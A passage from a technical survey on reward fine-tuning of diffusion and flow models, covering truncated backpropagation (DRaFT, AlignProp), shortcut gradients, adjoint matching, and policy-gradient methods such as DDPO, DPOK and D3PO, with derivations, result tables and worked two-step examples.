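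DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes extra gradients from each finished image. It adds a little fresh noise to the image, removes it with one network call, scores the result, and adds the gradient of that score to the total. With two such noise draws per image, Clark and colleagues needed about half as much training as with DRaFT-1, and each update took about 10% more computation.

Training through only the last step works, even though that step removes just the final trace of noise. This seems to be because all steps share their weights. Clark and colleagues trained LoRA weights through the last few steps, then switched them on for only part of sampling. The images changed substantially only when the new weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps, so what the network learned at the end of the chain had carried over to noise levels where it received no gradient.

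### How many steps help

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different values of $K$ for 10,000 updates each. The reward was Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. These are the average scores on test prompts:

| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 |
| $K = 50$ | 0.3033 |
| $K = 30$ | 0.3116 |
| $K = 10$ | 0.3431 |
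| $K = 5$ | 0.3500 |
| $K = 1$ | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |

The short chains scored higher even though each of their updates took less computation. Because training and testing used the same reward model, the scores measure how well each method raises that reward, which isn't quite the same as how much people like the images.

Prabhudesai and colleagues got a different ranking with HPSv2 on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. On their scale, $K = 1$ reached 2.91, $K = 10$ reached 3.14 and random $K$ reached 3.30. People also preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's in 71% of comparisons for image quality and 65% for match to the prompt. Random $K$ mixes short chains with long ones, so it differs from always using the full chain, which both groups found worse than the alternatives. They disagree about whether 10 steps are better than one, but they trained for different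 lengths of time with different settings, which might be enough to reverse a modest gap.

A 2026 result on video also favours more steps. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tuned Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its reward came from a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about the video, such as whether the motion looks physically plausible. The score is from VBench-2.0, a separate video benchmark on which the original model gets 52.99:

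| Steps $K$ | VBench-2.0 score | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Repeated runs of the $K = 4$ version varied with a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance could explain both the gain from the fourth step and the whole gain from training with $K = 1$. The rise from one step to three is much too large to be chance.

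This conflicts with DRaFT less than it first appears to. *Diffusion-DRF* stopped at four steps, while DRaFT's scores started to fall between 5 and 10, and $K = 5$ slightly beat $K = 1$ in DRaFT too. The amount of noise a step removes also varies. *Diffusion-DRF* trained its video model with 25 steps on a schedule that spends most of them at high noise. If its sampler spaces them in the usual way, the last four start from a latent that is 40% to 50% noise, so they remove much more noise than the last five of Stable Diffusion's 50 steps, which start much closer to the finished image.

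The reward may also matter. A gradient from the last step can adjust colour and texture, which may be enough to raise an image preference score, but correcting how an object moves probably requires changes earlier in denoising. AlignProp offers some support for this. When Prabhudesai and colleagues disabled the fine-tuned weights for part of sampling, they found that the early steps mostly affected the image's content and the late steps its fine detail. This remains a guess because nobody has yet run the same range of $K$ on both kinds of task.

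*Diffusion-DRF* checkpoints its denoising steps, yet each extra step added 6 or 7 GB, far more than a stored latent needs, so the checkpointing evidently left other intermediate results in memory. Much of the 56 GB at $K = 1$ is used outside the denoising steps, since the gradient has to pass through the video decoder and a 7-billion-parameter reward model before it reaches any denoising step. At $K = 2$, replacing the original decoder with a lighter one cut peak memory from 81 to 63 GB.

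### Shortcuts to the early steps

Truncation never gives the early steps a gradient of their own, although they largely determine the layout of an image, as *LeapAlign* (2026) points out. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, found a way to reach any step for the memory of one. They start by writing the deterministic sampler as a single sum,

$$x_0 = x_T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c),$$

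where $h_t$ is the size of a step and $v_\theta$ is the velocity. The weights affect $x_0$ directly through each term, and indirectly because each term shifts the later latents. Dropping the indirect effects leaves

$$\frac{d\,r(x_0)}{d\theta} \approx -\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\, \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\, \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial \theta}.$$

This amounts to replacing every $J_s$ with the identity matrix. The sum then has no products across steps that could explode, so an update can pick one random $t$ and keep only that step's activations. Over a training run, these updates cover the whole chain, including the early steps.

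Dou and colleagues prove that the error is at most $\lambda\rho L/(1-\lambda)$, where $\rho$ bounds the reward's gradient, $L$ bounds the path's sensitivity to the weights, and $\lambda$, which must be less than 1, measures how strongly the latents on a path depend on one another. The guarantee is weak unless $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound is $\rho L$, the largest size the shortcut gradient can have. They argue that $\lambda$ is small because a related parallel sampler converges in a few rounds. This is hard to reconcile with their own measurement of full gradients that explode with depth, since a small $\lambda$ would keep the full gradient small.

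The experiments are better evidence than the bound. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the shortcut ran in about half the time of AlignProp with random $K$, and the reward rose faster per update. Backpropagation through only the last step became unstable partway through training. In a separate test, Dou and colleagues computed the gradient with respect to the starting noise of one image. The shortcut took 1.9 seconds and used 10.3 GB of memory. Of two methods that follow the full chain with reduced memory, one took 17 seconds and used 16 GB, and the other took 27 seconds and used 19 GB.

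*LeapAlign* keeps one link between steps by picking two random points on the path and connecting them to the finished image with two long jumps. The reward model scores the image the sampler produced, but the gradient passes back through the jumps. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a long jump can land far from the real image. The reward gradient is then taken at the real image but passed back through jumps that lead to a different one, which makes training unstable.

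FlowBP saves all the latents and velocities during sampling, then reruns only a few chosen steps with gradients enabled. The rerun velocities equal the saved ones, so the sum can reproduce the finished image exactly. At most one matrix $J_s$ enters the gradient, and memory depends on the number of chosen steps instead of the length of the path. On three flow-matching models, FlowBP's variants beat earlier gradient methods on most measures of preference, quality and composition. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) similarly replaces the reward gradient at a noisy latent with the gradient at the finished image, because the exact version needs too much memory.

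### Adjoint matching

These methods are all designed to raise the reward. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) targets the distribution $p^*$ from the derivation of DPO, which reweights the reference model's images by $e^{r/\beta}$. It treats fine-tuning as a control problem in which the reference model supplies each noisy denoising step and the fine-tuned model adds a steering term $\sigma_t u_\theta$. The objective penalizes steering in proportion to $\|u_\theta\|^2$.

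The best steering produces exactly $p^*$ if the sampler is memoryless, meaning it adds enough noise along the way to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Otherwise, the starting noise biases the result. For diffusion models, the memoryless sampler is the standard noisy one from Ho and colleagues.

Training begins by sampling a path and saving its latents. It then carries the reward gradient back along the path, but through the frozen reference model:

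$$a_0 = \frac{1}{\beta}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}, \qquad a_t = a_{t-1}\,J_t^{\text{ref}}.$$

The vectors $a_t$ are called adjoints. They become fixed targets for an ordinary regression, which in outline is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big\|u_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \sigma_t\,a_t\big\|^2.$$

Each term involves one noisy latent and one network call, as in pre-training. No weight gradient passes between steps, so the network can learn each step separately. The backward pass through the reference model must still make its network calls in sequence, but it can run with only one step's activations in memory at a time.

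The "lean" adjoints differ from the true gradient of the reward along the path because they leave out the steering term's effect on how a change to one latent spreads to the next. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that omitting these compute-heavy terms does not change the optimum. *Adjoint Matching* reports better prompt following, more variety and better generalisation to human preferences outside the training reward than earlier methods. A related method, VGG-Flow, instead uses the gradient of a learned value function as its target, according to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026).

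### What remains once memory is handled

Training with the reward gradient is very efficient when that gradient exists. Clark and colleagues raised the score of the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10, more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the policy gradient method from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. DDPO's published curve for this reward came from a faulty implementation, so they used corrected results from DDPO's developers for the comparison. In those results, DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. On HPSv2, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware.

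The advantage can be much smaller on a large model. An update took 24 seconds with *Diffusion-DRF* and 75 seconds with Flow-GRPO, which has to generate a group of videos for each prompt. But *Diffusion-DRF* reached its best checkpoint after 1,500 updates and Flow-GRPO after 500, so their total compute was similar, at 158 and 167 GPU-hours. *Diffusion-DRF* scored higher, 55.38 against 50.64, though the two methods also used different rewards. Stopping the gradient early reduces the computation in the backward pass, but each update still needs new samples, which take many network calls to generate.

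Training instability also remains a problem. *Diffusion-DRF* still collapses after about 3,000 updates, and DRaFT's images eventually become nearly identical. Shorter chains prevent exploding gradients but don't correct a flawed reward, and a more efficient optimiser exploits the flaws sooner.

Finally, the reward must be differentiable, whereas a policy gradient needs only the reward's value. Developers can sometimes make a reward differentiable. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in a differentiable form to reward images that compress well, and Prabhudesai and colleagues replaced a yes-or-no answer with an object detector's confidence. A person's choice between two images has no derivative, so these methods can learn from it only through a reward model that imitates people's choices and supplies a usable gradient.

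## Treating each denoising step as a decision

A policy gradient makes the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely and those that led to low-scoring images less likely, without using the derivative of the reward. Two groups independently applied this idea to Stable Diffusion in May 2023. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) combined a policy gradient with a KL penalty.

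### The denoising decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task that takes several decisions in a row. The task is always in some state. An agent picks an action according to its policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action. The action leads to a new state, and the agent may collect a reward. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything that matters for what happens next. DDPO maps denoising onto this description as follows:

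| Decision process | Denoising |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A prompt $c$ and pure noise $x_T$ |
| State | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | The next image, $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The Gaussian step $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
| Next state | $c$, $t-1$ and $x_{t-1}$, with no further randomness |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step, zero before it |

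In denoising, the action is the next image, so after the starting noise all the randomness comes from the policy, unlike in a game or a robot task, where the environment usually adds some too. The policy's probabilities have a simple formula, so training can use 50 known probabilities, one for each step, in place of the unknown probability of the finished image.

Training needs a noisy sampler, but many people later use the model with a deterministic one. In experiments by Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reported in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, most of the improvement from training remained after this switch. They used DDPO to raise a model's ImageReward score, which started at 0.32. After training with the usual amount of noise, the score was 0.92 with noisy sampling and 0.84 with deterministic sampling. With the noise scaled up by 20% during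 training, the scores were 1.03 and 0.92, and with 50% they were 0.91 and 0.77.

### Deriving the policy gradient

The goal is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. Writing it as an integral over whole denoising paths avoids the probability of the finished image. For one prompt,

$$J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, r(x_0, c)\, dx_{0:T}.$$

Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, we can replace $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ with $p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. This turns the gradient back into an average over paths that the model can sample:

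$$\nabla_\theta J = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, r(x_0, c)\, dx_{0:T} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

The last form follows because a path's density is the product of the starting noise's density and the density of each step. The starting noise's density drops out because it does not depend on the weights. Fan and colleagues state that moving the derivative inside the integral requires the path density times the reward, and the gradient of that product, to be continuous in $\theta$. The result is the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992 and uses the reward only as a number that multiplies the other terms.

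For a Gaussian step with fixed variance, each term is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\big(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big).$$

The last bracket is the noise the sampler added. The update moves the mean of each step toward the sample drawn at that step if the image turned out well, and away from it if the image turned out badly.

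The recorded images count as constants because the derivative acts only on the density. The integral runs over every possible path whatever the weights are, so changing $\theta$ changes the density of each sampled path but not the path itself. Backpropagation through the sampler instead computes how the image would move if the weights changed and the noise stayed the same. Mixing the two calculations ruins the update, because if the training code let gradients flow into $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z$, the log-density would reduce to $-\|z\|^2/2$ plus a constant, and its gradient would be zero.

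The code can therefore work through the saved path one step at a time. It runs the network on $x_t$, computes the log-density of the saved $x_{t-1}$, multiplies it by the reward, and runs one backward pass. It adds the resulting gradient to a running total and discards the activations before moving to the next step.

Checkpointed backpropagation needs about as much activation memory and as many network calls as the policy gradient, but the policy gradient passes no gradient between steps. This avoids a product of matrices that could explode, and the gradients for different steps can be computed in any order or on different machines. A random subset of them, suitably rescaled, still gives an unbiased estimate of the sum. The policy gradient also doesn't require backpropagating through the image decoder or the reward model. One of DDPO's developers released a LoRA version that fine-tunes Stable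 Diffusion with less than 10 GB of GPU memory.

### One update by hand

In the earlier linear two-step chain, each step multiplies by a shared factor $a = 0.8$ and adds noise with standard deviation 0.6. Suppose the reward is $-x_0^2$, so finished values near zero are best. The variance of $x_0$ is 1, so the average reward is −1. Suppose the sampler records the path $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 1.1$, $x_0 = 0.5$. Its reward is −0.25, so its advantage over the average is $-0.25 - (-1) = 0.75$.

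The derivative of each step's log-density with respect to $a$ is the added noise times the step's input, divided by the variance of 0.36:

$$\text{first step: } \frac{(1.1 - 0.8)\times 1}{0.36} = 0.833, \qquad \text{second step: } \frac{(0.5 - 0.88)\times 1.1}{0.36} = -1.161.$$

The first step landed above its mean, so a larger factor would have made it more likely, while the second landed below its mean and would have been more likely with a smaller factor. The two gradients sum to −0.328, and multiplying by the advantage gives −0.246. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.775. The density of the first step falls by 2.1% and that of the second rises by 2.8%, so the density of the whole path rises by about 0.6%.

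The update went in the right direction, because a smaller factor pulls $x_0$ towards zero, but the gradient estimate from a single path often has the wrong sign. The variance of $x_0$ is $a^4 + 0.36a^2 + 0.36$, so the exact gradient of the expected reward at $a = 0.8$ is −2.62. Single-path estimates have a standard deviation of about 10. Even for this model, with one weight and two steps, it would take about 1,500 paths to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient.

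### Comparing each image with its own prompt

Subtracting the average reward reduces the noise in the gradient. If every reward in the example were 10 points higher and the update used the raw rewards, the standard deviation would be 17 instead of 10. The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples.

Image generators train on many prompts, and some are easier than others. With one average for all of them, a poor image for an easy prompt could count as a success and a good image for a hard prompt as a failure. DDPO therefore keeps a running mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the rewards for each prompt, and uses the advantage

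$$A = \frac{r(x_0, c) - m_c}{s_c}.$$

All steps on a path receive the same advantage, whether or not they helped.

A running mean includes rewards from older versions of the model. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) instead generated several images per prompt in the same round and compared each image's reward with the average reward of the others. This beat the running mean in a small test with an aesthetic reward. With four images per prompt, their full method, LOOP, scored 0.786 on matching colours to objects, compared with 0.682 for DDPO, but with two images per prompt it did no better than DDPO. They compared the methods at an equal number of prompts, so LOOP had more images to learn from, which may explain some of the gain. The group-relative advantages in later flow-matching methods use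 the same idea.

Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final reward from the noisy image $x_t$. They subtracted this prediction from the actual reward, which gave each step its own baseline. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

### Reusing a batch: importance sampling and clipping

The derivation assumes that the current model sampled the path. One weight update breaks that assumption, so plain REINFORCE has to discard each batch after using it once. DDPO has a variant of this kind, but its stronger variant makes several updates per batch. It corrects for the change in the model by importance sampling, which weights each step by the ratio of its new density to its old one:

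$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t(\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

The code can save the denominator as a single number when it samples, so it needs no copy of the old model.

Gupta and colleagues describe this correction as unbiased, which is true for a single decision. For a path, the exact correction is the product of the ratios of all 50 steps, which can vary enormously. Using only each step's own ratio leaves out changes in which noisy images the model reaches and what it does afterward. The formula is exact before the first update, when every ratio is 1, and remains a good approximation while the two models are close.

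Clipping removes the incentive to move them far apart. DDPO borrows it from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\Big)\right].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The worked example shows why the formula also takes a minimum. After the update, the two steps of the recorded path have ratios of 0.979 and 1.028, and the advantage is positive. The second step's ratio is above the upper limit, so the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant and has no gradient. The first step has become less likely even though the path was good. Its minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so training can make the step more likely again. *TMPO* (2026) calls this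 asymmetry essential. The published formula for DPOK clips the ratio without taking the minimum, so neither step would receive a gradient.

Both DDPO and DPOK use $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, which looks extremely strict. The value is probably this small because common implementations average the log-density over the numbers in the latent instead of summing it. With 16,384 numbers, an averaged ratio of 1.0001 corresponds to a change of about 1.6 in the full log-density, or a factor of about 5 in the density.

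The limit also works unevenly. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, wrote out the ratio for a Gaussian step. With $\Delta = \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_\theta$ and $z$ the noise that the sampler drew,

$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{\Delta \cdot z}{\sigma_t}.$$

The second term averages to zero and the first is never positive, so most ratios fall below 1. Steps with a positive advantage then rarely reach the upper limit, so the limit does little to restrain overconfident updates towards high-scoring images. The spread of the ratios also depends on $\sigma_t$, so steps with little noise hit the limit often and steps with a lot of noise almost never do. Wang, Liang and colleagues fix both problems by shifting and rescaling the log-ratio at each step. They worked with flow-matching models, but the formula also applies to DDPO's Gaussian steps.

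Even so, clipping helps. Gupta and colleagues found that training without it was less stable and ended at a lower reward. They also compared DDPO with simpler policy gradients on Stable Diffusion 2, using T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether objects have the attributes that the prompt asks for. These are average scores on test prompts, over three runs for each trained model:

| Training | Colour | Shape | Texture |
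|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| REINFORCE | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with a per-prompt baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from the plain policy gradient. Importance sampling and clipping added a smaller but consistent gain. The baseline gave a clear gain only on texture.

### Why training must include guidance

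DDPO samples with classifier-free guidance, so the training code has to apply the same guidance when it computes the log-densities. Otherwise, it will calculate the noise incorrectly. Suppose guidance raises the mean of a step from 0.8 to 1 and the sampler draws 0.9. The noise lowered the value by 0.1, but code that leaves out guidance would calculate that the noise raised it by 0.1. A good reward would then raise the mean when it should lower it.

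The error from using the unguided log-density on guided samples does not average out over many samples, because the gradient of that log-density has a nonzero average over them. Even a reward that was the same for every image would therefore change the weights. Applying guidance correctly doubles the number of network evaluations in training, as it does in sampling.

### The KL term in DPOK

The KL penalty in the usual objective depends on the probabilities of finished images, which have no usable formula. Fan and colleagues therefore penalise an upper bound, which adds up the divergence of each step:

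$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between the two distributions of whole paths. Looking only at the finished images discards information, which can only make the two models harder to tell apart. In the two-step chain, lowering the factor from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a bound of 0.026, while the true divergence between the finished values is 0.015. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* objects that a penalty of this kind discourages changes to the sampling process even when the distribution of finished images stays the same.

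The penalty can also be computed one step at a time. At each saved $x_t$, the code runs the frozen model as well, compares the two means and adds the gradient of their squared distance. With LoRA, the frozen model takes no extra memory, because switching off the added matrices recovers it. DPOK leaves out one part of the exact gradient, which is the effect that changing an early step has on later penalties by altering the noisy images that follow. Including it would mean treating the sum of the later penalties as an additional reward. Fan and colleagues dropped it to save computation and found that training worked well without it.

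They tested the penalty by fine-tuning on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". With the penalty, the model scored highly on both ImageReward and aesthetic quality. Without it, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Gupta and colleagues omit the penalty, citing DDPO's finding that it made no difference to final performance. The two findings are compatible if "performance" means the reward used for training, because a penalty can protect qualities that this reward doesn't measure.

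### What DDPO and DPOK achieved

DDPO's main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps and 256 new images per round. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes four rewards:

- Compressibility is the negative size of the image in kilobytes when saved as a JPEG file.
- Incompressibility is the same file size with a positive sign.
- Aesthetic quality is the score of the LAION aesthetic predictor.
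- Prompt alignment uses LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe the image. The reward is the similarity between that description and the prompt, according to a text comparison measure called BERTScore.

The prompts for the first three were as simple as "a cat". The alignment prompts combined an animal with washing dishes, playing chess or riding a bike, because the original model often failed to depict such scenes.

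Reward-weighted regression trains on the model's own images, with weights based on their rewards. DDPO beat both variants of it on all three rewards in the comparison, and the version of DDPO with importance sampling did best. Because both methods learned from fresh images in every round, this is good evidence for using exact step probabilities.

The models also changed in ways nobody had requested. Training for aesthetic quality produced minimalist black-and-white drawings, which may partly reflect the developers' faulty implementation of the predictor. Training for alignment shifted the images towards a cartoon style, perhaps because animals doing human activities mostly appear in cartoons in the original training data. With enough training, every reward led the model to destroy the content of its images.

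The fine-tuned models generalised to new prompts. The aesthetic and alignment models were trained on prompts about 45 common animals. The aesthetic model's style also appeared in images of other animals and everyday objects, and the alignment model improved on unseen animals, unseen activities and new combinations of the two. The evidence consists of example images, which show that generalisation happens but not how reliably.

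In DPOK, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using LoRA, with ImageReward as the reward, which brings their experiments closer to human preferences. For their main comparison, they fine-tuned a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", using 20,000 images per model. They compared this with supervised training on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward. Eight people compared the results and preferred DPOK's images for both quality and match to the prompt. Because the supervised model was never trained on its own improved images, the test can't separate the benefit of the policy gradient from that of fresh data.

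DPOK could also correct a bias in the original model. For the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand, Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey. Fine-tuning on that prompt made the model draw flowers and raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12.

Training on many prompts at once gave smaller gains and needed 50,000 images. The ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a test set for image generators. Aesthetic scores rose slightly in both cases. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on multiple prompts took more time, tuning and engineering.

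### The price of a policy gradient

The gradient is noisy even in the two-step example, and real models have more sources of noise. In *Advantage Weighted Matching*, Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025) found one in the training target. They proved that, apart from the error of taking finite steps, raising DDPO's step probabilities amounts to ordinary denoising training with the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ as the target instead of the clean image $x_0$. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one varies more. For a flow-matching model halfway through 50 evenly spaced steps, their formula implies a variance of about 27 for each number in the latent, compared with at most 4 for the clean target. In pre-training experiments on small images, training with the noisy target also took longer to reach the same quality.

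A wide range of prompts makes the problem worse. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) ran DDPO on Stable Diffusion 2 with 1,600 varied prompts. Many ratios stayed at the clipping limit, and the reward fell. The paper's own method did better, although DDPO used 10 times as many samples and 50 times as many gradient computations. Adding a KL penalty brought only small net gains. DPOK's success with 183 prompts suggests that variety alone doesn't make a policy gradient fail, but that run relied on a learned baseline.

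Averaging out the noise takes many images, and each needs a reward. DDPO used 50,000 reward queries to reach its corrected aesthetic score of 7.4, or about 195 rounds of 256 images. With guidance, each image takes 100 network evaluations, so sampling alone required about 5 million. These experiments use automatic rewards because a person who spent ten seconds on each image would need almost 139 hours to supply them, and training would have to stop after every round to wait.

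Importance sampling lets the model reuse each batch of images for a few updates, but the importance ratios soon drift too far from 1 and the model has to generate new images. Existing preference pairs don't include the denoising paths that produced their images, so this approach can use them only to train a reward model that scores the new images.

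## Turning one human choice into an update at every step

In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced direct preference for denoising diffusion policy optimization (D3PO), which trains a diffusion model on people's choices between two finished images, without a reward model. Because the training code saves the denoising path behind each image, it can apply one choice to every step. It makes each step towards the preferred image more likely and each step towards the other image less likely.

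### From rewards to action values

DPO treats an output as a single decision and expresses its reward through the ratio of two probabilities. D3PO applies the same algebra to a single denoising step. A half-finished latent has no reward of its own, so the method uses an action value instead. The action value $Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1})$ is the final reward to expect after moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ and denoising as well as possible from there. At each noisy latent, the model should choose steps with high action values without straying far from the reference model:

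$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x_{t-1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c)}\big[Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\big).$$

Yang and colleagues give the solution as

$$p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,e^{Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1})/\beta},$$

so $Q^*$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two step probabilities. The formula lacks the constant that would make the probabilities add up to 1, and this turns out to matter.

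The Bradley–Terry model compares the total rewards of two paths. Yang and colleagues replace each total with the action value of the path's first step, and they argue in Proposition 2 that this changes the predicted choice very little. When both paths start from the same noise $x_T$, the substitution gives a DPO loss for the first denoising step alone. Training on this loss would use only the first of each path's 20 steps.

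To use those steps as well, D3PO assumes that if a person prefers an image, every step on its path was better than the matching step on the other path. Yang and colleagues borrow this assumption from game-playing programs, which often reward every move of a won game and penalise every move of a lost one. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through $f$-divergence Minimization* (2024) describes this as a reward of +1 for each step on the preferred path and −1 for each step on the other.

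Under that assumption each step gets its own logistic loss. Write $w$ for the preferred path and $l$ for the other, and let

$$\ell_t^w = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c)}, \qquad m_t = \ell_t^w - \ell_t^l, \qquad L_t(\theta) = -\log\sigma(\beta\,m_t).$$

For Gaussian steps, the log-ratio compares two distances:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

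It is positive when the fine-tuned model's mean is closer than the reference model's to the latent that the sampler actually drew.

### The training loop

One round of D3PO works as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw one starting noise $x_T$ and sample two paths from it with gradients switched off. The paths separate because the sampler adds different noise at each step. Save all the latents.
2. Show a person the two finished images and record +1 for the preferred one and −1 for the other. For a tie, record 0 for both.
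3. Replay the saved paths from $t = T$ down to 1. At each step, run the trainable and reference networks on both saved latents, compute $L_t$, and update the weights before moving on.
4. Generate new images with the updated model and repeat.

A tie has no effect, because the two zeros turn the loss into the constant $\log 2$. Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for most experiments, with 20 denoising steps, $\beta = 0.1$ and LoRA on the attention layers. The weights change after every step, so one human choice produces 20 updates, and every update after the first is applied to a model slightly different from the one that sampled the paths. D3PO has no importance ratio to correct for this mismatch.

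The reference model also changes in the experiments with human labels, where each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. This considerably weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the original. If every round reached the ideal DPO solution, each would multiply the distribution by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so ten rounds would give the same result as one round with a tenth of the $\beta$.

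### One pair in numbers

The two-step chain from earlier can supply a pair of paths. The reference model multiplies by 0.8 at each step and adds noise with standard deviation 0.6, and the better "image" is the one closer to zero. Both paths start at $x_2 = 1$. The preferred path goes to 1.1 and then 0.5, and the other goes to 0.5 and then 1. Suppose earlier training has lowered the trained model's factor to 0.7, and take $\beta = 1$.

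At the last step of the preferred path, the reference mean is 0.88, the fine-tuned mean is 0.77 and the saved value is 0.5. On the other path, the means are 0.4 and 0.35 and the saved value is 1. The log-ratios are

$$\ell^w = \frac{0.38^2 - 0.27^2}{0.72} = 0.099, \qquad \ell^l = \frac{0.60^2 - 0.65^2}{0.72} = -0.087.$$

The margin $m$ is 0.186 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.186) = 0.604$, slightly below every pair's starting loss of 0.693. The fine-tuned model already favours the preferred path's last step, and the update lowers the factor further.

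The first step gives the opposite result. Its log-ratios are −0.097 and 0.069, so the margin is −0.167 and the loss is 0.780. This update raises the factor to make the move from 1 to 1.1 more likely. But 1.1 was a worse position than 0.5, and the preferred path won only because its last step happened to make up for the first, so D3PO's assumption is false for this pair.

### Does training on whole paths need 100 GB?

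A DPO loss for the whole path would avoid that assumption:

$$L_{\text{path}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\Big).$$

Yang and colleagues reject backpropagating through the full denoising chain because it takes too much memory. They estimate that each latent takes about 6 GB even with LoRA and that a path has 20 to 50 latents, for a total of more than 100 GB. Those figures multiply to 120 to 300 GB, and the four GPUs they list have 128 GB in total.

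Since a saved latent is tiny, the 6 GB must consist mostly of activations, perhaps with some network weights that all the steps could share. The code needs the activations of every step at once only if it adds up the entire loss and then backpropagates in one go. It doesn't have to, as the gradient shows:

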